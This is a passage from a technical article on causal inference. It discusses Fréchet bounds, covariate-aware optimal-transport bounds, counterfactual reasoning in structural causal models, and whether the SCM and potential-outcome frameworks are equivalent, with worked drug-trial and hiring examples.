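| **Total** | $p_0$ | $1 - p_0$ | $1$ |

No cell can be negative. Applying that to each of the four in turn gives

$$\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0) \;\le\; h \;\le\; \min(p_1,\; 1 - p_0).$$

These are the *Fréchet bounds*. They are *sharp*, meaning that no narrower interval would be correct, because every value of $h$ between them produces a legitimate table. Deriving such a range when the data and assumptions don't fix a single value is called *partial identification*.

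In the trial, $p_1 = 0.7$ and $p_0 = 0.5$, so the drug helps between 20% and 50% of patients. The share harmed is always 20 percentage points lower, so it lies between 0% and 30%. At the low end, which is the severity-score model, the drug harms nobody. At the high end, it helps every patient who would have stayed ill without it and harms 30% of all patients, and nobody would stay ill both with and without it. Neyman's $r$ falls from about 0.65 at the low end to about −0.65 at the high end. The value of 1 that he recommended is impossible here, because two yes-or-no outcomes with different recovery rates can't be perfectly positively correlated.

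Outcomes on a scale obey similar limits. If $F_1$ and $F_0$ are the cumulative distributions of $Y_1$ and $Y_0$, then

$$\max\{0,\; F_1(y_1) + F_0(y_0) - 1\} \;\le\; P(Y_1 \le y_1,\, Y_0 \le y_0) \;\le\; \min\{F_1(y_1),\; F_0(y_0)\}.$$

The upper limit occurs when everybody keeps the same rank under both treatments, and the lower limit when the ranking reverses, so that whoever does best with the treatment does worst without it. *Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes* (2026) uses extreme couplings like these to derive sharp bounds on averages that involve both potential outcomes. Some researchers assume that one particular coupling is the true one, which goes beyond ignorability.

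### How covariates narrow the range

In a randomised trial, researchers don't need covariates to find the marginal laws. Covariates still help narrow down the coupling, because it has to fit the marginal laws within every covariate group as well as overall.

Suppose that half of the patients in the trial carry a genetic marker. Among carriers, 90% recover with the drug and 30% without it. Among non-carriers, 50% recover with the drug and 70% without it. Together the groups reproduce the trial's 70% and 50%. We can apply the Fréchet bounds to each group and average the results:

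| | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without it | Helped | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 90% | 30% | 60–70% | 0–10% |
| Non-carriers | 50% | 70% | 0–30% | 20–50% |
| All patients, using the marker | 70% | 50% | 30–50% | 10–30% |
| All patients, ignoring the marker | 70% | 50% | 20–50% | 0–30% |

The results for non-carriers refute the assumption that the drug harms nobody, which was compatible with the pooled results. Non-carriers' recovery rate is 20 points lower with the drug than without it, so at least 20% of them, or 10% of all patients, recover only without it. The marginal distributions of the potential outcomes are therefore enough to refute this claim about their joint distribution.

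Splitting patients into groups can't widen the bounds, because any set of couplings within the groups combines into a coupling for the whole population. How much it narrows them depends on the split. The marker raised only the lower bound on the share helped, from 20% to 30%. If we split the trial by age instead, the recovery rates might be 90% with the drug and 70% without it for the young, and 50% and 30% for the old. The drug would then help 20–30% of the young and 20–50% of the old, which is 20–40% of all patients. Only the upper bound moves, and the data are still compatible with the drug harming no one.

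The width of the interval in any group equals the smallest of $p_1$, $1-p_1$, $p_0$ and $1-p_0$. In the pooled trial this is 30 percentage points, and among carriers it is 10. It is zero only if everyone in the group has the same outcome under one of the treatments. Covariates therefore determine the joint distribution only if they predict at least one potential outcome perfectly, as the severity score would if doctors could measure it. Ordinary medical records are unlikely to predict either outcome nearly that well.

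In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) derived the sharp bounds on the share harmed for experimental and observational data. Computing them requires estimates of how outcomes depend on covariates, and Kallus's method still gives valid, though wider, bounds when most of those estimates are wrong. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) extends the approach to harm that occurs through different routes, such as directly or through an intermediate variable. It also starts from marginal distributions and leaves the dependence between them unspecified.

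### Bounds by optimal transport

For outcomes on a scale, and for quantities such as the variance of the effect, we find the bounds by searching all couplings for those that make the quantity smallest and largest. Mathematicians call this kind of search *optimal transport*, and usually picture it as moving a heap of sand into a new shape with the least total effort. Here the old shape is the distribution of $Y_0$, the new shape is the distribution of $Y_1$, and the effort of moving a grain from $y_0$ to $y_1$ is the function of the two outcomes that we want to bound, such as $(y_1 - y_0)^2$. With covariates, each grain must stay within its covariate group.

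*Tightening Causal Bounds via Covariate-Aware Optimal Transport* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how much the restriction can help. Treatment raises the average outcome from −1 to 1 in one group and lowers it from 1 to −1 in another group of the same size. The pooled distributions with and without treatment are identical, so if we ignore the groups, the treatment could have had no effect on anyone, which would make the average squared effect zero. If we use the group averages, we can conclude that the average squared effect is at least 4.

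When covariates are continuous, it is hard to compute bounds that couple the outcomes of treated and untreated people only if their covariates match. Lin and colleagues instead allow couplings between people whose covariates differ, with a penalty that grows with the difference. When the penalty's weight is zero, the bounds don't use the covariates, and as the weight increases, they approach the sharp bounds. If the distributions were known exactly, the bounds would be valid at every weight.

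A test of the method used a randomised trial in which about 30% of students received access to a scholarship incentive, with first-year grades as the outcome and earlier grades as the covariate. Without the covariate, the estimated correlation between a student's two potential grades could be anything from −0.997 to 0.997. With it, the range was −0.592 to 0.887, about 74% as wide. If the incentive had changed every student's grade by the same amount, the correlation would be 1, so the result suggests that some students gained more than others. The upper end of the range calls for some caution, because it was still falling as the penalty rose (it was 0.932 at the lowest positive setting) and the theoretical guarantee on estimation error gets weaker as the penalty grows. The range also still includes strongly negative correlations, so most of what one would want to know about an individual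 student remains unknown.

The same trial gave a more practical result about Neyman's old problem, that the formula for the uncertainty of an average effect includes the unknown variance of the individual effects. Researchers conventionally set this variance to zero, which overstates the uncertainty, and a better lower bound on the variance reduces the overstatement. Lin and colleagues estimate that using earlier grades in the bound would let a trial reach the same precision with about 5% fewer students than using the best bound without them.

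In *Causal Partial Identification via Conditional Optimal Transport*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2025) prove, assuming only the separate form of ignorability, that the bounds contain exactly the values that are possible when only the marginal laws given the covariates are known. But they show that the obvious way to estimate these bounds can fail however large the sample. Suppose that in a study of twins, one of each pair gets the treatment, no two pairs have the same covariates, and outcomes have the same distribution with and without treatment, whatever the covariates. The smallest possible average size of the effect is then zero. But if covariates must match exactly, the only coupling left in the sample pairs each twin with the other. When the twins' outcomes are unrelated, the estimate converges to the average gap between two random draws, which is greater than zero, so the estimated lower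 bound would wrongly rule out a treatment that does nothing. Their remedy is to sort people into covariate cells that shrink as the sample grows, but slowly enough that each cell still contains plenty of people.

High-dimensional data make the problem worse, since few people resemble each other in hundreds of respects. In *Partial Identification under High-Dimensional Potential Outcomes and Confounders via Optimal Transport*, Wang, Zhang and Gao (2026) deal with outcomes that have many components. They calculate the transport cost in the few directions where the treated and untreated distributions differ most, and approximate the rest from one-dimensional projections. This gives a valid lower bound on the average squared effect, though not always the sharp one.

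### When doctors' choices are informative

All of these methods use ignorability to find the marginal laws. If researchers can get those laws from another source, they may learn more about the joint law from treatment decisions that are not ignorable. *Sharp Fréchet–Hoeffding Bounds under Selectively Incomplete Observation* (2026) lets treatment depend on the two potential outcomes in any way, but assumes the marginal laws for the whole population are known. Subtraction then gives the missing marginal law in each arm, as it gave the effect on the treated in the hospital.

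Suppose a second hospital serves the same population and gives the drug to half of its patients. Of those it treats, 90% recover, compared with 70% of the others. We know from the trial that 50% of all patients would recover without the drug, so the treated patients' recovery rate without it must be 30%, because $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.5$. By the same reasoning, 50% of the untreated patients would have recovered with it. The treated and untreated patients therefore have the same recovery rates, with and without the drug, as the carriers and non-carriers, so the drug again helps between 30% and 50% of patients and harms at least 10%. The trial alone puts the share helped between 20% and 50% and is consistent with no harm, because assigning treatment by coin toss makes the two arms alike.

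## How a structural causal model fixes the joint law

Under ignorability alone, the share of patients harmed by the drug could be anywhere between 0% and 30%. A fully specified SCM gives a single value, because its equations determine each patient's outcome under either treatment and its noise distribution determines how common each kind of patient is. The equations and noise distribution can also be used to answer questions about a single patient.

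### Infer, change, recompute

The three steps in Pearl's procedure for answering a counterfactual question are abduction, action and prediction. Suppose a patient took a drug and recovered, and we want to know whether they would have recovered without it.

1. *Abduction*: infer the noise from what happened. In the severity-score model, treated patients recover if their score is below 0.7, so this patient's score lies between 0 and 0.7, with every value in that range equally likely.
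2. *Action*: change the treatment. We replace the equation for $T$ with $T := 0$.
3. *Prediction*: recompute the outcome with the noise from the first step. Without the drug, patients recover if their score is below 0.5, so the probability is $0.5/0.7$, the same 71% as before.

If we skipped the first step, the score could be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the answer would be 50%. That is the recovery rate if nobody gets the drug, which is an interventional quantity.

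Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give an invented example in which the first step matters most. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. With a certain drug, all the resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Giving everybody the drug would therefore lower survival from 40% to 25%. But the doctors mostly give it to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients have.

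The drug would have saved only about 2% of the untreated patients who died. It saves only resistant patients, and few of those who died untreated were resistant, because most resistant patients received the drug and most of those who didn't survived anyway. It would have killed about 89% of the untreated patients who survived. The doctors chose well whom to treat, even though the drug is harmful on average.

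The joint counterfactual law comes from the same calculation without the first step. Each noise value $u$ gives one outcome with the drug and one without it, which places the patient in one of the four cells. We then add up the probability of the noise values that lead to each cell:

$$P(Y_1 = y_1,\, Y_0 = y_0) = P\big(\{u : f_Y(1,u) = y_1 \text{ and } f_Y(0,u) = y_0\}\big).$$

The same $u$ appears in both conditions. If we drew fresh noise for each treatment instead, the marginal laws would stay the same, because each involves only one draw. But the two outcomes would be independent, and the severity-score equation would imply that the drug harms 15% of patients instead of none. Sharing the noise therefore links the two outcomes. Park and colleagues point out that an SCM shares the noise by definition. In their own framework, the modeller chooses how much two hypothetical worlds share, from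 nothing to everything.

Shared noise doesn't force a patient's two outcomes to resemble each other, because the noise can have a separate component for each treatment. Let $A$ equal 1 with probability 0.7 and let $B$, independently, equal 1 with probability 0.5. In the equation

$$Y := T A + (1-T) B,$$

the patient keeps the same pair $(A, B)$ whatever the treatment, but only $A$ matters with the drug and only $B$ without it. This is an SCM for the independent outcomes. We can construct one for any other coupling of the trial's margins in much the same way, by letting the noise be the pair of potential outcomes itself.

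### Alice at another dose

De Lara's example of Alice shows how much can depend on the choice of SCM. The trial in the example assigns doses at random between 0 and 10. At dose $t$, health scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean

$$m(t) = 10 \sin\!\left(\frac{\pi t}{14}\right).$$

Alice scored 5 at a dose of 4, below the average of $m(4) \approx 7.82$. The average at a dose of 6 is $m(6) \approx 9.75$, but the score Alice would have had at that dose depends on the model.

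The first of three SCMs adds standard normal noise to the mean, so $Y := m(T) + U$. Alice's score implies $U \approx 5 - 7.82 = -2.82$. Keeping this value and changing the dose gives $9.75 - 2.82 = 6.93$.

The second model reverses the sign of the noise at high doses:

$$Y := m(T) + s(T)\,U,$$

where $s(T)$ is 1 for doses up to 5 and −1 for doses above 5. Alice's dose was below 5, so we infer the same $U$ as before. At a dose of 6, however, her bad luck turns into good luck, and she scores $9.75 + 2.82 = 12.57$.

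In the third model, the noise is a whole random curve, with a value $W_t$ for every dose, and the equation $Y := W_T$ picks out the value at the dose received. Each $W_t$ is normal with mean $m(t)$ and standard deviation 1, and the correlation between the values at doses $t$ and $t'$ is $\exp(-(t-t')^2/8)$. (The paper prints this formula without the minus sign, which would make correlations exceed 1.) Mathematicians call such a random curve a Gaussian process. Alice's score fixes one point on her curve and leaves the rest uncertain. The correlation between doses 4 and 6 is $\exp(-1/2) \approx 0.61$, so the usual formula for correlated normal variables gives her score at a dose of 6 a mean of

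$$9.75 + 0.61 \times (5 - 7.82) \approx 8.0$$

and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 - 0.61^2} \approx 0.8$.

| Model | Alice's score at dose 6 | Alice's gain | Average gain | Share of people who do worse at dose 6 than at dose 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive noise | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Sign-reversing noise | 12.6 | 7.6 | 1.9 | 17% |
| Gaussian process | 8.0 on average | 3.0 on average | 1.9 | 1.5% |

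No trial could distinguish these models, whatever its size or doses. In all three, scores at a given dose have the same normal distribution, because $U$ and $-U$ are identically distributed. But the first two models' answers for Alice differ by 5.6 points, about three times the average benefit of the higher dose.

The first two models give exact answers because her score reveals $U$ exactly, whereas it reveals only part of the noise in the third. That precision doesn't mean the evidence for them is better. The sign-reversing model would be plausible if, for example, people who break the drug down quickly get too little from a low dose and do best on a high one. Choosing between the models would require knowing how the drug works in the body.

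### What a graph adds

The three models have the same graph, $T \to Y$, and the same distribution of outcomes at each dose. They therefore have the same causal graphical model, which is not enough to answer the question about Alice.

Models that agree on every trial can even give opposite counterfactual answers with certainty. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, half of patients survive if treated, and half survive if untreated. In one model, the treatment makes no difference to anybody. In the other, every patient survives either with the treatment or without it, but not both. If a patient took the treatment and died, the first model implies that they would have died without it too, and the second that they would have lived.

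Larger graphs do rule out some joint laws. In an SCM with independent noise terms, each variable is independent of the variables it doesn't affect, given its direct causes. De Lara proves a version of this for several hypothetical worlds at once, called the *joint Markov property*. Given the values of a variable's direct causes in all the worlds, the variable's values across those worlds are jointly independent of the values of the variables it doesn't affect. This holds because, once the direct causes are fixed in every world, only the variable's own noise can still influence it.

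For example, suppose the drug works only by breaking a fever, so the graph is $T \to M \to Y$, with $M=1$ if the fever breaks. The fever breaks in 90% of patients with the drug and 50% without it. Of the patients whose fever breaks, 75% recover, compared with 25% of the others. Recovery rates are then 70% with the drug and 50% without it, as in the original trial.

A patient whose fever would break, or persist, both with and without the drug must have the same outcome in both cases, because the direct cause of recovery and the noise are the same. The drug can therefore harm only patients whose fever it affects. The joint Markov property also implies that how a patient's fever responds to the drug is independent of how their recovery responds to the fever.

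We can apply the Fréchet bounds to each arrow. The drug breaks a fever that would otherwise have persisted in 40–50% of patients, and does the reverse in 0–10%. Breaking the fever brings about recovery in 50–75% of patients and prevents it in 0–25%. The drug can do harm by breaking a fever in a patient who needed it to recover, or by keeping up a fever in a patient who needed it to break. The greatest possible share harmed is thus

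$$0.5 \times 0.25 + 0.1 \times 0.75 = 0.2.$$

Without the fever data and the graph, the upper limit was 30%. The lower limit is still zero. The graph has narrowed the range of joint laws, but more than one is still possible. Specifying the equations and the noise would determine which one holds.

### One-step-ahead laws

In the fever example, the causal graphical model doesn't specify how a patient's fever with the drug relates to their fever without it, or how recovery after the fever breaks relates to recovery if it persists. De Lara generalises this to any graph without cycles. A variable's *one-step-ahead counterfactual law* is the joint law of the values it would take under every possible setting of its direct causes. The name refers to interventions one step earlier in the causal order.

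In the original trial, the one-step-ahead law for recovery is the four-cell table. The fever example has two such tables, one for each arrow, and in the dose example the law describes an entire curve for each person. The causal graphical model determines the margins of each law, but not how the values depend on one another.

To find how outcomes are related across worlds, we combine the laws in causal order. Let $S^M(m, m')$ be the probability that a patient's fever status is $m$ with the drug and $m'$ without it. Let $S^Y_{m,m'}(y, y')$ be the probability that a patient's outcome is $y$ when their fever status is $m$ and $y'$ when it is $m'$. Then

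$$P(M_1 = m,\, M_0 = m',\, Y_1 = y,\, Y_0 = y') = S^M(m, m')\; S^Y_{m,m'}(y, y').$$

When $m = m'$, the second factor is zero unless $y = y'$, so, as noted earlier, the drug can't change the outcome without changing the fever.

De Lara's main theorem is that every SCM with independent noise gives rise to a set of one-step-ahead laws that imply the same answers as the SCM to all counterfactual questions, and that every such set of laws comes from at least one SCM. Two SCMs agree on all counterfactuals if and only if they have the same one-step-ahead laws. De Lara therefore calls the graphical model together with these laws the *canonical representation* of an SCM.

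Nothing else in an SCM affects counterfactuals. If we measured severity from 0 to 100, or replaced it with a fitness score that runs the other way, the equation and the noise would look different, but the four cells would be the same. For the original trial, an SCM adds one number to the causal graphical model, the share of patients the drug helps. Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl used this kind of representation in 1994 to calculate bounds on counterfactual probabilities. De Lara wants analysts to use it to choose a joint law without changing anything a trial could test.

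Having more than two treatments adds further restrictions. Patients' ranks can be perfectly reversed between two doses, but not between every pair of three doses. If the order of patients at dose 1 is the reverse of their order at doses 2 and 3, then their order is the same at doses 2 and 3. The sign-reversing model therefore reverses ranks between doses on opposite sides of 5 but preserves them among doses on the same side. With a continuous range of doses, the theorem also requires that the outcome at a randomly chosen dose be a well-defined random variable. This rules out Gaussian processes whose values at different doses are all independent, although independent outcomes were allowed in the two-arm trial.

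### Assumptions hidden in an equation's form

The additive equation $Y := h(T) + U$ determines the joint law completely. It implies rank preservation, because anyone with a higher $U$ than somebody else has a higher outcome at every dose. It also implies that changing the dose from $t$ to $t'$ shifts everybody's outcome by the same amount, $h(t') - h(t)$. These are cross-world assumptions, and a researcher makes them just by choosing the additive form, which can look like a harmless default.

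If we multiply $m(T)$ in Alice's additive model by a constant other than 1, the model no longer fits the trial, but people still keep their ranks. Changing the mean of the noise has the same result. To change the joint law and still fit the trial, we have to change how the noise enters the equation, as in De Lara's sign-reversing model.

The additive assumption is partly testable, because it implies that the distribution of outcomes has the same shape at every dose and differs only in location. De Lara proves that when outcomes at each dose are normally distributed, an additive model can fit only if the variance is the same at every dose. An additive model cannot fit the original yes-or-no trial, because no shift turns a 50% recovery rate into a 70% one. But even when an additive model fits the data, that is no evidence of rank preservation, because the sign-reversing model fits the same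 data equally well.

Rank preservation is possible without additive noise. Let $G(u \mid t)$ be the quantile function of the outcome under treatment $t$, so that $G(0.9 \mid t)$, for instance, is the 90th percentile. If $U$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the equation

$$Y := G(U \mid T)$$

reproduces any set of outcome distributions. Researchers therefore sometimes say that, "without loss of generality", the outcome is a non-decreasing function of a single noise term.

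For interventions, they are right. Whatever the original equation $f$ and its noise $U'$, the outcomes $f(t, U')$ and $G(U \mid t)$ have the same distribution for each $t$. But the pairs

$$\big(f(1,U'),\, f(0,U')\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \big(G(U \mid 1),\, G(U \mid 0)\big)$$

can have different joint distributions. For example, rewriting the independent-outcomes equation in this form gives the severity-score model with the scale reversed. The recovery rates are still 70% and 50%, but the share harmed falls from 15% to zero. De Lara warns against such rewritings in work on counterfactuals, where the only valid justification for a particular form is that the analyst has chosen the joint law it implies. Rank preservation can be a reasonable choice, in De Lara's view, as long as people recognise it as one.

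The warning applies to research on *counterfactual fairness*, which requires that a decision about someone be the same as it would have been if, say, their sex had been different. Under rank preservation, a woman whose income is in the top tenth for women has a male counterpart whose income is in the top tenth for men. A different joint law could give her a poorer counterpart and change whether a lender's decision counts as fair to her. According to De Lara, studies in this field often use additive noise by default without discussing what it implies about counterfactuals.

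A researcher can sometimes use an additive model without accepting its joint law. Some methods for inferring the direction of causal arrows from observational data assume an additive model, but De Lara points out that they need the model only to fit the data. A researcher can use such a method to find the graph, then combine the graph with any joint law it allows.

### How rarely experiments settle counterfactuals

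Bareinboim and colleagues ask how often an SCM's counterfactuals follow from its observational and interventional distributions. For a given SCM, they say that the counterfactual level *collapses* to the interventional level if every SCM with the same interventional distributions also has the same counterfactual distributions. Observation counts as an intervention that changes nothing. If the counterfactual level collapsed, experiments could in principle answer every counterfactual question.

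The separate distributions of the two potential outcomes sometimes determine their joint distribution. In one example, a coin toss determines $T$ and the outcome copies it, so $Y := T$. If everybody recovers with a drug and nobody recovers without it, each patient's two outcomes are certain, and only one joint distribution is possible.

The *causal hierarchy theorem* shows that such cases are exceptional. For any finite set of variables with finitely many values, the SCMs for which any of the levels collapses have measure zero, so an SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution over SCMs has probability zero of collapse. Here, two SCMs count as the same if they agree on all counterfactuals. The theorem also covers the lower step, from intervention to observation, where no SCM collapses.

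The idea behind the proof for the upper step is to make a small change that no experiment can detect. In the trial, we can take 1% of all patients from those who always recover and 1% from those who never do, and swap their outcomes without the drug:

| | Always recovers | Helped | Harmed | Never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity-score model | 50% | 20% | 0% | 30% |
| After the swap | 49% | 21% | 1% | 29% |

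The recovery rates remain 70% and 50%, but the drug now harms somebody. In a model with many variables, it is harder to find a change that leaves the results of every intervention the same, but there is a proof that a suitable change exists for almost every SCM.

In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove a version of the theorem that doesn't rely on a measure over SCMs, so it avoids the objection that nature doesn't draw SCMs at random. They show that the cases where the counterfactual level collapses to the interventional level form a *meagre* set, which is small in a topological sense. They also show that data can never verify that the truth lies in such a set, even if the researcher can sample from every conceivable experiment. Verifying a hypothesis here means having a series of tests that keep the risk of wrongly accepting it below a fixed limit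 and, if it is true, accept it with a probability that approaches 1 as the data grow.

The trial shows why this is impossible. Its results would settle the joint law if, for example, nobody ever recovered without the drug. A single untreated recovery would refute that assumption, but a trial with none, however large, would still be compatible with an untreated recovery rate of one in a billion. Ibeling and Icard conclude that no experiment can verify an assumption strong enough to let us infer arbitrary counterfactuals from experiments. Their result also covers particular quantities, including the share of patients helped and the probability that a treated patient who recovered would have stayed ill without the drug.

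Neither theorem measures how far the possible answers can differ. If 1% of patients recovered without the drug and 70% with it, the trial would not determine the exact share helped, but would narrow it to between 69% and 70%. Under both theorems, data and a graph can still determine some counterfactual quantities, such as the effect of treatment on the treated. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that their theorem does not make causal inference impossible in general, because conclusions can rest on assumptions as well as data.

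Scientists can sometimes justify such assumptions from what they know about a mechanism, just as we know that a guess doesn't affect how a coin lands. Bareinboim and colleagues mention molecular biology and Newtonian physics as fields where it may be possible to work out the equations and then calculate any counterfactual. They consider it essentially hopeless to find a fully specified SCM for most complex systems that involve people.

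## Whether the two frameworks are formally equivalent

A fully specified SCM determines the joint counterfactual law and conditional ignorability doesn't, but this difference may come from how much people assume rather than from the frameworks, since a potential-outcome model that assumes only ignorability leaves most details open. Judea Pearl has long held that the frameworks are equivalent. In a blog post, *Judea Pearl on Potential Outcomes*, Pearl (2012) writes that "a theorem in one is a theorem in the other" and that every assumption in one has an equivalent in the other. Researchers can therefore use the two interchangeably.

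Pearl's complaint about the rival school is practical. He calls researchers who avoid causal diagrams and structural equations on principle "arrow-phobic". He writes that they can still reach correct conclusions, much as someone who refused to multiply could get by with addition. But he thinks they end up making assumptions whose plausibility they cannot judge.

### Translating in both directions

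An SCM derives potential outcomes from interventions, so consistency, which Neyman and Rubin have to assume, becomes a theorem. If a patient's treatment was $t$ anyway, setting it to $t$ changes nothing.

To go the other way, we start with the potential outcomes of every patient $\omega$ and define a function that looks them up:

$$f(t, \omega) = Y_t(\omega), \qquad Y := f(T, \omega).$$

Setting $T := t$ then gives $Y_t(\omega)$. In the invented trial, the noise only needs to encode which of the four kinds of patient $\omega$ is.

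De Lara proves that this works for any potential-outcome model that satisfies consistency and has a finite number of treatments. A single random number $U$, uniform between 0 and 1, is enough to generate the treatment, the covariates and all the potential outcomes together, and each equation picks out its own variable. The resulting SCM gives the right answer to every question about changing the treatment, but it may be a very poor description of how the other variables affect each other. Its only arrow between observed variables is $T \to Y$, so age has no effect on recovery in the SCM, even if older patients actually recover less often because of their age. The association between age and recovery comes entirely from the shared noise $U$.

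Wang and colleagues describe a construction that keeps the arrows of the causal graph. Each variable's noise term is the list of its one-step-ahead potential outcomes, and its equation selects one of them. The noise terms of different variables are independent only if their lists are.

### Which potential-outcome models an SCM can represent

A potential-outcome model can fail to match an SCM in more ways when it includes interventions on several variables. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (Ibeling and Icard, 2023) works out exactly what an SCM requires. Its potential-outcome models consist of a finite set of units, a probability for each unit, and a list of potential outcomes that may be incomplete. For example, a model can include recovery with and without the drug but leave undefined what would happen if a patient's fever were maintained. The SCMs it considers define every variable under every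 intervention. Such an SCM *represents* a potential-outcome model if it implies the same joint distribution for all the outcomes on that model's list.

Let $w$ be some intervention, possibly none at all, and let $Y$ and $Z$ be two variables. Every such SCM satisfies two conditions for each unit:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{Composition:} && Y_w = y \text{ and } Z_w = z \;\Rightarrow\; Z_{w,y} = z\\
&\text{Reversibility:} && Y_{w,z} = y \text{ and } Z_{w,y} = z \;\Rightarrow\; Y_w = y
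\end{aligned}$$

According to composition, if we make an intervention $w$, also forcing $Y$ to take the value it already has under $w$ doesn't change $Z$. Consistency is the special case in which $w$ is no intervention. According to reversibility, if forcing $Z$ to be $z$ makes $Y$ equal $y$, and forcing $Y$ to be $y$ makes $Z$ equal $z$, then $Y$ equals $y$ when we force neither. Ibeling and Icard prove that an SCM can represent a potential-outcome model if and only if we can fill in the missing outcomes so that the completed model satisfies both conditions.

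They give an example with one unit and two yes-or-no variables that violates both. Suppose the unit is a patient, $X$ is whether the patient takes a drug, and $Y$ is whether the patient recovers:

- The patient takes the drug and recovers, so $X=1$ and $Y=1$.
- If somebody made the patient take the drug, the patient would not recover, so $Y_{X=1}=0$.
- If somebody prevented the recovery, the patient would still take the drug, so $X_{Y=0}=1$.

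Composition fails because making the patient do what they would do anyway changes the outcome. Reversibility also fails, because if it held, the second and third facts together would imply that the patient stays ill when left alone.

No SCM with these two variables can represent this patient, but this may be only because "takes the drug" covers two different doses. The patient may have chosen to take one tablet, whereas the people enforcing treatment would have given two, which is too many. If $X$ is instead the number of tablets, a simple SCM fits all the facts, with the equation $X := 1$ and a rule that the patient recovers unless $X = 2$.

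Ibeling and Icard's main theorem is that every potential-outcome model is an *abstraction* of a finer model that an SCM can represent, meaning that we can obtain it from the finer model by merging values or grouping variables. Merging is harmless if the merged versions of a treatment have the same effect on each unit, as might be true of 300 and 400 milligrams of aspirin. Imbens and Rubin require this when they rule out multiple versions of a treatment. The theorem proves only that the finer model exists mathematically, so we might not be able to find its extra distinctions in the world.

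Researchers who use potential outcomes often rely on composition without mentioning it. Suppose doctors prescribe a drug at random, but patients don't always comply. A standard formula gives the average effect on *compliers*, the patients who would take the drug if and only if a doctor prescribed it:

$$\text{effect on compliers} = \frac{\text{effect of prescribing on recovery}}{\text{effect of prescribing on taking the drug}}.$$

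The usual justification is that nobody does the opposite of what the doctor prescribes, and that the prescription affects recovery only through the drug. Ibeling and Icard construct models that satisfy both assumptions, but where the formula gives 0.5 and the true effect on compliers can be as high as 0.75. In these models, some patients recover if we make them take the drug, but not if we also set the doctor's prescription, whichever one we choose. This can't happen in an SCM, because the doctor must have prescribed one thing or the other. Composition therefore supplies the missing step, and Ibeling and Icard read much of the literature as relying on the implicit assumption that an SCM could represent its models.

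### Strong and weak equivalence

Markus (2021), in *Causal effects and counterfactual conditionals*, argues that Pearl has established only a weak form of equivalence. Pearl can express his own theory in the notation of potential outcomes, but according to a summary of the paper from CUNY, Markus's university, this shows only that two ways of writing Pearl's theory are equivalent. Strong equivalence would require Pearl's theory and the potential outcomes theory to make the same claims about the world, and Markus thinks they differ too much for that.

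In the reply *Comparing Rubin and Pearl's causal modelling frameworks*, Weinberger (2022) objects to Markus's test for strong equivalence, which compares individual models with their counterparts. For example, an SCM with no link between two noise terms rules out any correlation between them, whereas the matching potential-outcome model can leave open whether they are correlated. Weinberger answers that a different SCM, with the link, allows the correlation. He argues that the test should be whether each framework can describe, with some model or set of models, every scenario that the other can.

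Markus also points out that when an SCM is wrong about a person, its user has to accept false counterfactuals about that person, whereas potential outcomes refer directly to how the person would respond. Weinberger gives much the same answer, that the correct SCM can represent that person. Weinberger does concede one possible advantage to potential outcomes. An SCM user may link two noise terms because they believe the terms have a common cause or merely because they are unsure whether they do, and the link looks the same in both cases.

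The two sides have also argued over consistency. Suppose a job programme helps volunteers, but people forced to take part would resent it and gain nothing. Pearl thinks we should then reject any model in which the programme helps those people. But an experimenter who has studied only volunteers may not want to take a position on anyone else. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele therefore treats consistency as an assumption to examine case by case. Weinberger sees this as a choice between a general model with many commitments and a local one with few, and argues that researchers in either framework could describe both the volunteers and the people forced to take part.

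By Weinberger's standard, Ibeling and Icard's theorems are good evidence that the frameworks are equivalent in expressive power, at least if SCM users may refine their variables. Weinberger still agrees with Markus that Pearl had not established strong equivalence. Markus's worry about shared notation is also justified in one respect, because two researchers can both write $Y_1$ and mean different things by it.

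### Two answers about hiring

De Lara gives an example in which two analysts examine whether a hiring process is fair to women. Let $T$ be 0 for women and 1 for men, let $X$ measure work experience, and let $Y$ be the score that an applicant receives. The true equations are

$$T := U_T, \qquad X := \alpha T + U_X, \qquad Y := X + \beta T + U_Y,$$

where $U_Y$ is independent of the other noise terms. The number $\alpha$ is the effect of sex on experience, for instance because women get fewer opportunities, and $\beta$ is its direct effect on the score. Let $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, and let $U_Y$ average zero. Both analysts want to know how much higher an applicant with experience $x$ would score as a man than as a woman.

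The structural analyst changes $T$ in the equations and lets the change pass through to experience:

$$Y_{T=1} - Y_{T=0} = (\alpha + \beta + U_X + U_Y) - (U_X + U_Y) = \alpha + \beta = 3.$$

The second analyst posits potential outcomes $Y_0$ and $Y_1$, assumes that they are independent of sex given experience, and compares men and women with the same experience:

$$E[Y \mid X=x, T=1] - E[Y \mid X=x, T=0] = (x + \beta) - x = \beta = 1.$$

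Suppose a woman with an experience of 4 and average luck scores 4. The structural analyst concludes that, as a man, she would have had an experience of 6 and scored 7. The second analyst concludes that she would still have had an experience of 4 and scored 5.

Both analysts calculated correctly, but the structural analyst's potential outcomes don't satisfy the second analyst's assumption. Among applicants with an experience of 4, the women would have averaged 7 as men, but the actual men average 5. Potential outcomes that hold experience fixed do satisfy the assumption, because both groups then average 5.

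The analysts can even disagree about whom the process favours. If $\beta$ were $-1$, the structural analyst would find a one-point advantage for men and the second analyst a one-point advantage for women. The structural analyst would call the process fair only if recruiters gave women two extra points to offset their lost experience, while the second would call it fair if recruiters ignored sex.

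### When the analysts agree

De Lara's theorem explains when this kind of disagreement arises. Suppose that the outcome doesn't affect the treatment or the covariates, that the outcome's noise is independent of theirs, and that positivity holds. Write the outcome equation as $Y := f_Y(T, X, U_Y)$. Any potential outcome $Y_t$ that satisfies the separate form of ignorability given $X$ then has the same distribution as the first of these expressions, while the SCM's own potential outcome is the second:

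$$f_Y(t, X, U_Y) \qquad\text{and}\qquad Y_{T=t} = f_Y(t, X_{T=t}, U_Y).$$

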